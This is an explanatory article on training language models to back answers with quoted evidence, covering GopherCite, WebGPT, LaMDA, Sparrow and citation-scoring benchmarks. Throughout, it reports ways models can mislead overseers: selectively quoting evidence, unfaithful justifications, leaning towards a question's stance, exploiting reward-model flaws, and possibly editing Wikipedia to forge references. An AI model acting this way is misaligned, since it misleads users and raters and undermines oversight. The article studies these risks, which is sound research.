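# Training language models to justify their answers with evidence that non-experts can check

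## What it takes for a non-expert to check a model's answer

People ask language models about medicine, law and engineering because they cannot work out the answers themselves, so they also struggle to tell good answers from bad ones. One remedy is to train the model to justify its answers. A justification consists of claims, evidence for them (such as a quoted passage or a cited page the reader can open) and the reasoning that links the two. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind began training large models to do this around 2021, to help both ordinary users and the paid raters whose judgements are used to train the models.

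### One answer in four forms

A healthy woman of 67 who has never had a heart attack or stroke asks a model whether she should start taking low-dose aspirin every day to protect her heart. The model's answer is no.

A non-expert who sees only the answer can tell whether it is on topic and whether it fits what she has heard before. To check more than that, she has to do the research herself, which lay people do slowly and imperfectly. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people recruited online check single sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini models, using anything they could find on the web. They checked about 25 sentences an hour and judged 75.1% of them correctly.

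Suppose the model adds a link to *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022) by the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that issues advice on preventive medicine. The woman can quickly see who issued the advice and how old it is. Checking whether the page supports the answer takes longer, because the page is thousands of words long, uses odds ratios and letter grades, and gives different advice for different ages. If she stops at the first row, on people aged 40 to 59, she will think the decision is a matter of individual choice.

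A reader can find an exact quotation in its source within seconds. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) gave this speed as their reason for preferring quotations to links. For adults of 60 or older, the US Preventive Services Task Force's summary for clinicians reads, "Do not initiate aspirin for the primary prevention of CVD." The woman still has to interpret this sentence. CVD is cardiovascular disease, "primary prevention" is a technical term, and a lay reader may not notice that "initiate" limits the advice to people who aren't already taking aspirin.

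The fullest version of the answer also explains why the recommendation covers her. Primary prevention means prevention in people with no history of cardiovascular disease, and she has no such history, is over 60 and is asking about starting. She can compare each step with her own medical history, which she knows better than the model does. She can also see that the same quotation would not be a reason to stop if she had been taking aspirin since her fifties. The US Preventive Services Task Force notes that continuing in one's 60s or 70s has a different net benefit from starting then, and its modelling suggests that people might consider stopping at around 75. A model that cited "do not initiate" as a reason to stop would be quoting a real sentence that does not support its conclusion. The added reasoning gives her more to read, and a tired reader may accept a fluent chain of steps without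 checking it.

### Why training depends on people who can judge

The woman is a non-expert overseer: someone who must judge a model's answer without the knowledge or time to work it out independently. The raters who help to train models are often in the same position, and their mistakes travel further than hers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the basic recipe, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models:

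1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model trains to reproduce them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts here.
2. **Reward modelling.** The model produces several answers to the same prompt and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer. This took about 33,000 prompts.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model answers a further 31,000 prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. People label nothing at this step.

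The reward model turns comparisons into numbers. In the version that Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, used for a model that browsed the web, the difference between the scores r(A) and r(B) fixes the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. The method is appealing because nobody has to write down what a good answer is. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) observed that users often understand their own objective only implicitly, so they proposed learning the reward from users and then optimising it.

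The raters are the only source of information in this process about whether an answer is true. Suppose a rater compares two answers to the aspirin question, one for starting and one against, and does not know which is right. She may pick the better-written one, or the one that matches what her parents' doctor used to recommend. The reward model learns that preference like any other, and reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards it. The oversight problem is that when people cannot tell good answers from bad, training by human feedback rewards whatever looks good to them.

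Non-experts already make mistakes when they check facts. Jain and colleagues built an automatic checker with web search that judged sentences with 87.7% accuracy, compared with 75.1% for ordinary people on the same sentences. Nakano and colleagues found that their raters had trouble spotting subtle fabrications. More training data of the same kind would not fix this, because a larger reward model trained on the same raters' judgments would only predict their errors better.

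*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a person can contribute. People can do some tasks themselves, so a model can learn those by imitation. They cannot do others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but can recognise when they are done well, and there a reward model works. In the hardest cases, a person cannot judge an answer even when it is explained, because its flaw is too subtle for them to detect. Training a model to give evidence is an attempt to let people judge such answers.

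### Four questions about the same justification

Whether the attempt succeeds depends on what the person is judging. A justification can pass one test and fail another, and the aspirin case shows the difference between four such tests.

A source supports a claim if it would be enough to establish the claim, assuming the source is right. The quoted line is enough for a healthy woman of 67 who asks about starting, but not for a man who has had a heart attack, because the Task Force limited its advice to people without cardiovascular disease. A lay reader can often tell whether a source supports a claim by reading the passage.

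Menick and colleagues concluded from tests of their own system that not every claim supported by evidence is true. For example, in 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force advised that people aged 60 to 69 with a raised risk of cardiovascular disease should decide individually whether to start taking low-dose aspirin. A model that quoted the 2016 statement would have perfect support for advice that the Task Force has since withdrawn. The date on the page gives the reader some protection, but it does not help her judge the trials behind either version. The Task Force itself claims only moderate certainty for its current advice.

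A model can also mislead by quoting only some of the evidence. From the 2022 document, it could report that low-dose aspirin was associated with 12% lower odds of a non-fatal heart attack across 11 trials. The claim would be correct and its source sound, and the woman might well buy aspirin. Further down the same page, she would have found a 58% increase in major gastrointestinal bleeding, no significant effect on deaths from cardiovascular disease, and an absolute number of bleeds that rises with age, especially from 60. To notice the omission, she would have to read what the model left out, which the quotation was supposed to make unnecessary. Nakano and colleagues warned that their training method encouraged such selection, because raters judge the model by references it collects itself, which rewards it for picking the ones they will find convincing.

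The last question is whether the justification is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led the model to its answer. The model may have said no because its training data contained the advice, or because the woman's wording hinted at a no, and only then found a quotation. Menick and colleagues state that their method does not attempt to rule this out. The woman could not tell from her screen whether this had happened, but it hardly matters for this one decision if the evidence is sound and fairly chosen. It matters a good deal to anyone who wants to predict the model's next answer. WebGPT's answers seemed to lean towards the stance of the question, and a model with that tendency might have found the woman a quotation for yes if she had sounded keener on aspirin.

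### The assumption that checking is easier than answering

Training models to justify themselves makes sense only if a person can check a justification with less skill and effort than she would need to find the answer. Irving and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form, borrowed from the theory of computation. Let H be a judge with limited time. Alone, the judge can settle a question q only if H(q) is within reach. If a more powerful system may supply some extra object x, the judge can also settle questions of the form

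∃x. H(q, x)

that is, questions where something exists which, once shown, makes the answer easy to verify. Finding two factors of 8,051 is tedious, while multiplying 83 by 97 takes a moment. A quotation is meant to play the part of x.

The factoring analogy overstates how reliable human judges are. Multiplication exposes a wrong pair of factors every time, whereas people sometimes accept bad evidence. The analogy also works much better for checking whether evidence supports an answer than for checking whether it was fairly chosen. Evidence x is fairly chosen if it holds up against every piece of counter-evidence y, which has the form ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y). A reader who has only x cannot check that, so somebody has to look for y.

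Non-experts can plausibly judge whether a source supports a claim. Nakano and colleagues argue that raters find this much easier than judging an arbitrary claim, and agree with one another more, because the procedure for judging support can be written down unambiguously. The assumption that non-experts can do this seems safest when a single passage settles the matter and the reader understands its terms.

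Quoted evidence looks much weaker when the answer depends on weighing many findings. For its advice on aspirin, the US Preventive Services Task Force drew on 13 trials with 161,680 participants for the benefits and 14 trials for the bleeding, and commissioned a simulation to weigh one against the other. A lay reader can't redo that work from a quotation. She can check that the Task Force stated the conclusion, but she has to trust the Task Force that it is correct, which may be quite reasonable.

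Unfamiliar concepts can also prevent a non-expert from checking an answer. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over one lemma in a proof thousands of pages long. Experts could narrow the dispute to a single inference that the judge still can't assess because she doesn't know the concepts involved. They also worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. A reader who grew up hearing that a daily aspirin is healthy, for example, would tend to underrate an argument against it.

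For a non-expert's check to work, the model must also be unable to forge the evidence, and the reader must look at it. WebGPT could only run searches and follow links, but Nakano and colleagues pointed out that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create its own reference. Citations made WebGPT's answers appear more authoritative, so a reader who never opens them may trust the model more without having any better reason to.

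### Early experiments with chosen evidence

The first work on this problem tried to supply the missing counter-evidence. Irving and colleagues proposed a debate game in which two models take turns making short statements and a human judge picks the more truthful and useful model. Each model gains only by beating the other, and the researchers hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. Their first test used images of handwritten digits, with a small image classifier as judge. The classifier identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels. In theory, however, the method required the honest debater to carry out impractically long computations. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions that keep the honest debater's work manageable.

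Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, brought chosen evidence to written text and to human readers. They used multiple-choice reading exams for Chinese students of English. One model, the judge, learned to answer the questions. Each answer option i then got its own agent, which picked sentences E(i) from the passage S so as to maximise the judge's probability of that option:

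maximise p(i | E(i), Q, A) over E(i) ⊆ S

where Q is the question and A the list of options. The agents had to argue for their option whether or not it was right. They could not invent anything, only select.

People then answered 100 questions from each of two exam sets, seeing a single chosen sentence instead of the passage. The figures below are for RACE, the larger set, and for the agent that swayed people most often. Each RACE question has four options.

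| What people saw | Chose the agent's option when it was right | Chose it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| Sentence chosen by the agent | 74.6% | 31.1% |
| Sentence chosen by a person | 75.1% | 30.4% |

Perez and colleagues stress that agents supported right answers more than twice as often as wrong ones, but people already preferred right answers by more than three to one when they saw the options without any sentence from the passage. Showing people a genuine sentence from the passage, picked to persuade, roughly doubled the rate at which they chose a given wrong answer. Right answers gained somewhat more, 22 percentage points against 15.

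Showing people the sentences of all the competing agents together worked better. On RACE, they reached 73.2% accuracy while reading about a fifth of the passage, compared with 82.3% with the whole passage and 52.5% with none of it. Part of the gain over no passage came from seeing relevant text, since people reached 69.7% with sentences picked for their similarity to the question, without any agent arguing for an answer. With 100 questions, the 3.5-point difference is weak evidence that competition itself helps. The saving in reading time is clearer, but accuracy was nine points lower than with the whole passage.

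Agents that tried every sentence on the judge model and chose the one with the largest effect persuaded people less often (38.4%) than agents that had only learned to predict the judge's reaction (42.0%). Perez and colleagues suggest that the exhaustive search sometimes found sentences that exploited quirks of the judge and that no person would accept as evidence. The result is relevant to any attempt to train against an automatic judge, though it did not recur on the second exam set, which had far less training data.

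In these exams, the passage was short, trustworthy and certain to contain the answer. WebGPT and Menick and colleagues' system took their evidence from the open web, where none of that is guaranteed, and relied on human raters to decide which quotations were good enough.

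## Training on human ratings of quoted evidence

In 2022, Menick and colleagues at DeepMind built GopherCite from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. GopherCite answers a question with a short claim and a passage quoted word for word from a web page. *GopherCite* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), a post announcing the work, compared the two models on how many times Lake Placid has hosted the Winter Olympics. Gopher listed 1932, 1936 and 1980, of which 1936 was made up. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage that names 1932 and 1980, so a reader who knows nothing about winter sports can check the answer.

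GopherCite sends the user's question unchanged to Google Search and fetches up to ten pages. It writes many candidate answers, working through the pages in turn, and a reward model picks the one to show.

### Making the quotation exact

GopherCite writes its claim and its evidence as a single string. The claim goes in angle brackets, the title of the page in round brackets and the quotation in square brackets. Percent signs around the brackets let software find the boundaries. For the aspirin question, a good output would have "No" and a brief reason as the claim, the title of the Task Force's page as the title and the "Do not initiate" sentence as the quotation.

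A language model writes from left to right, so the order of the fields matters. If c stands for the web pages in front of the model, the probability of an output is

P(answer, evidence | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) × P(evidence | answer, question, c)

The model writes its answer first and then picks a passage to support it. This order let Menick and colleagues score an answer without its evidence, or supply a claim and have the model find a quotation for it. But it also means that the quotation defends an answer the model has already written. The model had the page in view when it wrote the answer, so the passage may well have shaped the answer, though the format does not require this.

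The researchers restricted what the model could write so that its quotations would be exact. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and drawing one. GopherCite may draw any token while writing the claim. In the title field, software blocks every token that would depart from the title of a page the model has been given. In the quotation, the model can only continue copying a passage, start copying another or stop. After copying "Do not initiate aspirin for the", for example, it could write "primary" but not "secondary", unless the page also contained that wording.

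Without this technique, called constrained sampling, the fine-tuned model produced perfect quotations about 75% of the time, so readers would have had to check every quotation against its source. The software was a prototype and let some errors through, so the researchers also penalised malformed, inexact or very short quotations during later training.

An exact quotation can still mislead. Some of the examples the researchers wrote to teach Gopher the format used an ellipsis to join fragments from different parts of a page. A model that quotes this way can leave out a qualification from the middle of a passage.

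### What the raters judged

Menick and colleagues had no good collection of answers with quotations to train on. They showed Gopher a few handwritten examples in its prompt and had it generate tens of thousands of candidates, instead of taking the usual approach of paying people to write answers. Contractors were then paid to pick out the good ones, which left about 5,000 examples to start from. The questions came mainly from two public collections, Natural Questions (factual queries that people typed into Google) and ELI5 (requests for explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five"). For the ELI5 questions, Gopher wrote only a claim, and a text-matching program found the passage closest to it on the source page.

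Raters then saw a question with two candidate answers, each with its quotation and the title of the page. The instructions warned them that the answers came from an untrustworthy model and might even be deliberate lies. They were to rely only on what was on the screen, without searching the web, and to assume that Wikipedia was always correct. They asked two things about each answer:

- **Plausible:** is it a reasonable, on-topic reply to the question, as if in a conversation?
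- **Supported:** is the evidence enough to convince you that the whole answer is true, without any further information?

Finally, raters chose the answer they preferred. If only one answer passed both tests, they had to choose it. Otherwise they could favour the one that was more helpful, more fluent or quicker to read.

An answer can pass one of the two tests, plausibility and support, and fail the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that do, and quoted a page making the same claim. Raters marked this as supported but not plausible. When asked for a town in West Yorkshire on the River Aire with a rugby league team, it named Castleford and quoted a sentence about Castleford's team. Raters marked this as plausible but not supported, presumably because the sentence doesn't mention the river or the county.

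Raters' judgments of support could depend on what they already knew as well as on the quoted source. The instructions told them to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false, so a rater who knew this and one who didn't could disagree about the same quotation. Even so, raters did not always reject answers they knew were false. For example, they accepted "wings" as a supported answer to what drinking Red Bull gives you, because of the company's slogan.

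These raters all lived in the UK, spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. To join the pool that produced the training data, they also had to agree with the researchers on at least 85% of a set of trial comparisons. Only 24 of the first 100 candidates met this threshold, and the pool eventually grew to 113 raters. Some candidates may have failed because their tastes differed from the researchers', since the threshold applied to overall preferences as well as to plausibility and support. But the results still come from non-experts who were carefully selected for this kind of work, and ordinary readers may do worse.

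### From ratings to a trained model

Menick and colleagues first fine-tuned Gopher on 5,151 different question-and-answer pairs whose answers raters had marked as both plausible and supported. They stopped early, after 60 updates of 128 examples each, to preserve Gopher's general abilities and the variety of its answers. The variety was useful later because choosing among 64 answers helps only if they differ.

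They then trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters on 33,242 comparisons between pairs of answers. Raters supplied 27,425 of these. The researchers generated the remaining 5,817 from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which annotators had already marked claims as supported or refuted by Wikipedia. Some of the generated pairs contained the same answer twice, once with its real supporting quotation and once with random sentences. When the researchers judged 50 generated pairs, they agreed with the automatic labels 87% of the time. The reward model learned to predict both which answer would win and whether each answer was plausible and supported.

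The reward model's input consists of the question, the claim and the quotation, but not the rest of the page. Menick and colleagues chose this input to match the information the raters had, so the model also fails to detect the same omissions, such as the bleeding risk in the aspirin case.

The researchers used the reward model in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. Left unchecked, this can make a model produce much the same high-scoring answer every time, so they added a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model:

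loss = (1 − α) × L_reward + α × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Training minimizes the loss. L_reward falls as the expected score rises. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the next-token probabilities of the model in training, π, have moved from those of the fine-tuned model, π₀. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. The researchers tried 0.05 and 0.1 and kept 0.1.

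The other use is reranking, in which GopherCite writes N answers to a question and the system shows the one with the highest score. This needs no further training, but answering a question takes roughly N times as much computation.

The researchers ran the cycle of rating and training four times for short factual answers and twice more for longer explanations. In each round, raters judged answers from the best models so far, so the reward model learned from the mistakes those models were still making.

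### How much the training helped

The table gives the share of answers that raters marked, by majority vote, as both plausible and supported. The human reference is the short answer and Wikipedia passage that annotators chose for Natural Questions.

| System | Natural Questions (115 questions) | ELI5 (121 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
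| Fine-tuned, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (ELI5: best of 16) | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Human reference | 83.5% | none |

Raters rejected about one in six of the human reference answers, so GopherCite's best result on Natural Questions is close to what careful people achieved. Much of the difficulty is in choosing the right passage. When Menick and colleagues paired each correct answer with the sentence in the article whose wording was closest to the question and answer, raters accepted only 51.3%.

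Reranking helped much more than reinforcement learning. On Natural Questions, reranking raised the fine-tuned model's score by 30 points, while reinforcement learning raised the score for first answers by 10. The best system on this set used reranking alone. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made the answers more alike, so there was less variety to choose from when reranking. They also note that reinforcement learning used four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions, which may be why it came out ahead on ELI5. With so few test questions, the margins of error are about six to eight points either way. The five-point lead for reranking alone on Natural Questions could therefore be chance, but the 30-point gain from reranking is far too large to be.

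On ELI5, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger number of candidates made the answers of the model trained with reinforcement learning less plausible. The reward model may have given the highest scores to well-quoted replies that did not answer the question, like the one about strawberries.

The test questions were probably easier than those users would ask. For ELI5, the researchers kept only questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link, which made it more likely that a quotable source existed. Raters preferred GopherCite's answers to the human reference answers 49.5% of the time on Natural Questions, and to the top Reddit answers 42.9% of the time on ELI5.

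### Declining to answer

GopherCite can also reply "I don't know". It does so when the reward model's score for its best answer falls below a threshold, and raising the threshold makes it attempt fewer questions. When it attempted 70% of them, more than 90% of its answers on Natural Questions were both plausible and supported, as were more than 80% on ELI5. Taking these figures as exactly 90% and 80%, and calling an answer good if it passes both tests, 100 questions from each set would turn out as follows:

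| | Good answers | Bad answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, answer all | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Natural Questions, answer 70 | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| ELI5, answer all | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| ELI5, answer 70 | 56 | 14 | 30 |

On Natural Questions, abstaining on 30 of every 100 questions avoids 13 bad answers but gives up 17 good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a bad answer is. Suppose a good answer is worth 1, a refusal 0 and a bad answer −c. Answering all 100 questions is then worth 80 − 20c, and answering only 70 is worth 63 − 7c. Abstaining is better when c is greater than 17/13, or about 1.3.

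Someone asking about aspirin would probably set c much higher than that, because a wrong answer could lead to a serious bleed, while someone settling a bet about the Winter Olympics might not. On ELI5, abstention avoids 19 bad answers and gives up 11 good ones, so it is worthwhile once c exceeds about 0.6. Abstention helps more there because the system's explanations were worse to begin with.

The reward model's score was a better guide to when to abstain than the probability GopherCite gave to its answer. But the score predicts what raters will approve of, so abstaining when it is low mainly screens out answers whose evidence looks weak. A false answer with a convincing quotation would get through. The 90% figure also doesn't show that GopherCite beat people, since the human reference had to cover every question.

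### Learning to browse, and citing in conversation

GopherCite reads whatever a single Google search returns. A few months earlier at OpenAI, Nakano and colleagues had trained WebGPT to do the searching itself. They gave versions of GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands for searching with Bing, following links, finding words on a page, scrolling and going back. At each step the model received a written summary of where it was and issued one command. The summary was its only memory of earlier steps.

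One command let the model quote from the current page. If the text it asked to quote was on the page, the browser saved it as a reference, along with the page's title and domain name. This made invented quotations impossible and was simpler than constrained sampling. After it finished browsing, the model used the saved quotations to write an answer about a paragraph long.

WebGPT could draw on several sources in one answer, but GopherCite had to support each answer with a single quotation. That format doesn't suit some claims, such as Menick and colleagues' example, "No US President was ever an AI researcher". There may be no single sentence to quote for this claim, even though a list of the presidents' occupations would settle it.

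GPT-3 could not use the browser, so OpenAI paid people to demonstrate how. They recorded 6,209 demonstrations, at about 15 minutes each, and made 21,548 comparisons between pairs of answers, at about 10 minutes each, for a total of more than 5,000 hours of work. DeepMind got its first examples by prompting Gopher, so it did not need human demonstrations, but it still needed people to rate the answers.

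OpenAI's raters followed a longer procedure than DeepMind's. They judged how trustworthy each source was, marked how well it supported each claim and compared the two answers on several criteria before giving an overall verdict of better, worse or equally good. Training used only the overall verdict. Nakano and colleagues tried having the reward model predict some of the other ratings too, but this did not significantly improve it. Even with this procedure, two raters agreed only 73% of the time.

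The best version of WebGPT chose among 64 answers. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, which suggests that the comparisons taught it something that imitation alone would not have. They preferred its answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. That figure is not comparable with GopherCite's 42.9% against Reddit answers, because DeepMind selected Reddit answers that cited a source and left GopherCite's quotations in, while OpenAI did not select for sourced answers and removed WebGPT's citations.

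WebGPT also gained more from reranking than from reinforcement learning. In 68% of comparisons, raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the model trained on demonstrations. With reinforcement learning, the figure was 58%, and combining the two methods added little. Nakano and colleagues note that a system making 64 attempts can visit many more pages and judge afterwards which were useful. They also suspect that reinforcement learning exploited flaws in the reward model more quickly.

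In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues at Google (2022) worked on factual claims in open-ended conversation. Their largest model had 137 billion parameters. LaMDA learned to imitate crowdworkers who researched claims with tools such as a search engine. It was trained without reinforcement learning, and it supported its claims with links instead of quotations, so readers had to find the relevant passages themselves.

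Thoppilan and colleagues at Google measured groundedness and "citation accuracy" among responses that made claims about the outside world. Groundedness was the share whose claims authoritative sources could support. Citation accuracy was the share that cited the web addresses of their sources, leaving aside well-known facts. As worded, the second measure checks whether a response cites a source, but not whether the source supports the claim. Making the model larger improved groundedness less than it improved the general quality of conversation. Fine-tuning improved groundedness considerably, but it remained below the crowdworkers' level.

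Later that year, DeepMind introduced Sparrow, a dialogue agent that could quote evidence for its replies. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was built on a 70-billion-parameter model. Only some replies in a conversation need evidence, so Sparrow had to choose when to search. In one version, it compared the probability that the next turn would be a search query with the probability of a direct reply. In another, it wrote half of its candidate replies with evidence and half without, and reward models picked the best.

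When Sparrow gave evidence, raters found its answers plausible and supported 78% of the time. This figure excludes factual claims that Sparrow made without evidence. Glaese and colleagues also gave Sparrow 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice, and people who tried to make it break one succeeded in 8% of conversations. The quotations helped raters verify claims, but Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that raters often lacked the knowledge or context to judge whether the evidence supported a claim.

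### What survives in current products

These four systems are no longer current, but companies still sell software that guarantees exact quotations. Anthropic offers developers a feature called Citations for its Claude models. The developer supplies documents, and Anthropic's software splits them into sentences and passes these to Claude with the user's question. Claude writes its citations in a standard format, and Anthropic explains that software then converts them into the quoted text and its position in the document.

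GopherCite copied its quotations word by word, with its sampling constrained to match the source text. With Anthropic's Citations feature, Claude only indicates a passage, and software copies it. This lets Anthropic guarantee in the feature's documentation, *Citations*, that every citation points to a real place in the supplied documents. Anthropic already gave this guarantee in 2025, and its current code samples use Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model.

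The guarantee does not cover whether a citation appears at all. In one example, Claude extracts facts from a document into named fields, and Anthropic tells developers to check that every field has a value and at least one citation, because the software doesn't ensure either. Anthropic also says that in its own tests, the feature produced citations with higher recall and precision than prompting did, which roughly means fewer statements without adequate support and fewer citations that contribute nothing.

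Menick and colleagues divided the problem into a mechanical part, making sure that a quotation is exact, and a human part, judging whether it supports the answer. Anthropic's guarantee covers only the mechanical part. If a model quoted "Do not initiate aspirin" as a reason to stop taking aspirin, the citation would still count as valid, and a person or an automatic verifier would have to catch the mismatch.

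## How the match between a claim and its source is scored

To measure how often a system misuses its sources, researchers have to check thousands of citations in the same way. Most methods follow five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Make each claim understandable without the rest of the answer.
3. Fetch the text that the answer cites for the claim.
4. Decide whether that text supports the claim.
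5. Combine the decisions into a score.

The fourth step is the hardest, but choices made at the others can also change the score a good deal.

### Claims that make sense on their own

A reader can't check the sentence "he was 25 years old" without knowing who he is and when he was 25. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, take this sentence from a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, "Wonderwall Music". The claim to check is that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. Adding only his name would not be enough, because whether he was 25 depends on the date.

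Researchers also have to choose how finely to split an answer. Suppose a model writes that low-dose aspirin makes non-fatal heart attacks less likely and major bleeding more likely, and cites a page that reports only the first effect. A method that scores whole sentences gives this sentence zero out of one, while one that scores individual facts gives it one out of two. Two benchmarks can therefore score the same answer quite differently.

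Splitting can also change a claim's meaning. The Task Force's advice against starting aspirin applies to people aged 60 or older. If the splitter drops the age, the source no longer supports the claim, although it supported the original sentence. Such errors are easy to miss. In *GANDR* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing legal answers, two law-trained annotators checked the tool's verdicts only on claims it had already extracted, so their check could not reveal claims that the tool had dropped or split too finely.

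### The "according to" test

Rashkin and colleagues at Google call their standard for support "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. A claim s is attributable to a passage P if a typical reader would agree, with whatever level of confidence the researchers choose, to the sentence

"According to P, s."

A claim that accurately reports P passes the test even if P is wrong. For example, an accurate report of the Task Force's 2016 statement on aspirin passes, although the Task Force has since withdrawn that advice.

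In the study by Rashkin and colleagues, trained annotators applied the test in two stages. They first read an answer without its source and said whether they could understand everything in it. The researchers hid the source at this stage because readers who can see it tend to use it to fill in whatever the answer leaves unclear. The annotators then saw the source and said whether it fully supported the answer. A single unsupported detail, misleading wording or missing context was enough to fail an answer.

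On one set of questions, models that had read the source passed about 87% of the time, while models that had not read it passed 22% to 25% of the time. On the second question, pairs of annotators agreed in 88% to 92% of cases, depending on the dataset.

Annotators agreed less often with two of the researchers, who carefully rated 50 examples from each of two tasks and settled their differences by discussion. Individual annotators matched the researchers' verdict on whether the source supported the text 86% of the time for news summaries and 78% for answers in conversation. The researchers tended to be stricter. In the conversations, most disagreements were about names, such as whether the "Adams" in a source was the John Adams in the answer. So the human labels used to test automatic verifiers depend partly on who the raters are and how much they assume.

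### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) turned the test into two scores that software can compute. Its benchmark, ALCE, has three sets of 1,000 questions, which systems answer from a fixed collection of 100-word passages. Each sentence in an answer counts as one statement.

Let s be a statement and C the set of passages it cites. Let φ(p, s) equal 1 if text p supports s, and 0 if it does not. The statement's recall is

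- 1 if C contains at least one passage and φ(all of C joined together, s) = 1
- 0 otherwise.

Citation recall is the average score over all statements in the answer. Joining the passages matters because two of them may each support only half of a statement.

Citation precision is an average over citations. A citation c is irrelevant if both of these hold:

- φ(c, s) = 0, so c does not support the statement by itself
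- φ(C without c, s) = 1, so the other citations support it without c.

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. If a statement cites two pages that each fully support it, both citations score 1, even though one would be enough. Gao and colleagues wanted this because readers may appreciate several citations for something as important as medical advice.

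Suppose a model answers the aspirin question with four statements:

| Statement | Citations | Recall | Citations that score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The Task Force advises people of 60 or older not to start aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. | A, the Task Force's summary, which supports it | 1 | A |
| 2. Aspirin makes major gastrointestinal bleeding more likely. | B, a review of the trials, which supports it, and C, a history of aspirin, which adds nothing | 1 | B |
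| 3. Everyone over 60 who already takes aspirin should stop. | D, the Task Force's full statement, which does not support it | 0 | none |
| 4. The number of bleeds rises with age. | none | 0 | none |

Recall is 2/4 because two of the four statements have full support. Precision is also 2/4 because two of the four citations score 1. C is irrelevant because it does not support statement 2, while B alone does. D scores 0 because its statement has a recall of 0.

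Statement 4 is true and page D would have supported it, but the model cited nothing. The omission lowers recall and leaves precision unchanged. The model could raise both scores to 2/3 just by deleting statement 3.

An answer can score well without being useful. Gao and colleagues copied the first two sentences of the top search result and cited that result, which scored 98.7% on both measures. But on questions with several correct short answers, the copied text contained only 18.9% of the correct answers, while ChatGPT's responses contained 40.4%.

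*On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the precision rule can also wrongly classify two sources as irrelevant when they contain the same information. Suppose a statement says that aspirin prevents some heart attacks but causes bleeding. Pages E and F both report the first effect, and page G reports the second. The rule classifies E as irrelevant because E does not support the whole statement by itself, and F and G support it without E. F is irrelevant for the same reason, although the statement needs either E or F.

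A human rater could avoid this by marking E and F as partial support. In 2023, Gao and colleagues could not find a model that identified partial support reliably, and ChatGPT did poorly when they tried it.

### How software decides

ALCE computes φ with an entailment model, which predicts whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The cited passages are the premise and the statement is the hypothesis. Gao and colleagues used TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on six public datasets of labelled pairs.

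Newer benchmarks mostly use a general-purpose language model as the judge. It receives the claim, the source and written instructions, and returns a verdict, usually with a reason. Researchers can change the labels by rewriting the instructions, without training a new model. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examines ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for deep research agents, which search over many steps and write reports with citations. The benchmark's judge gives credit for partial support when it scores precision, but requires full support for recall.

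Language models now seem able to recognise partial support, at least when the evidence is short. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested a judge on clinical claims paired with exact quotations. Two annotators labelled 70 pairs as full, partial or no support. They agreed with the judge on 91% and 89% of the pairs, and with each other on 91%. Both annotators accepted all 30 pairs that the judge had called fully supported, so when the judge erred, it was nearly always too strict.

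Other difficulties remain:

- **Inference and numbers.** One of Rashkin and colleagues' examples is the claim that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader also has to know that these films make up the trilogy, and assume that the claim refers to the cinema versions. A verifier that looks for the number 558 will reject the claim, and a lenient one may accept a wrong sum.
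- **Missing text.** A verifier sees only the text that software gives it. If the software cuts a long page short or a publisher blocks access, a good citation can fail. Hwang and colleagues report that ScholarQA-CS2 can award half credit when only the title of a source is available, which avoids some unfair failures but lets a plausible title earn points.
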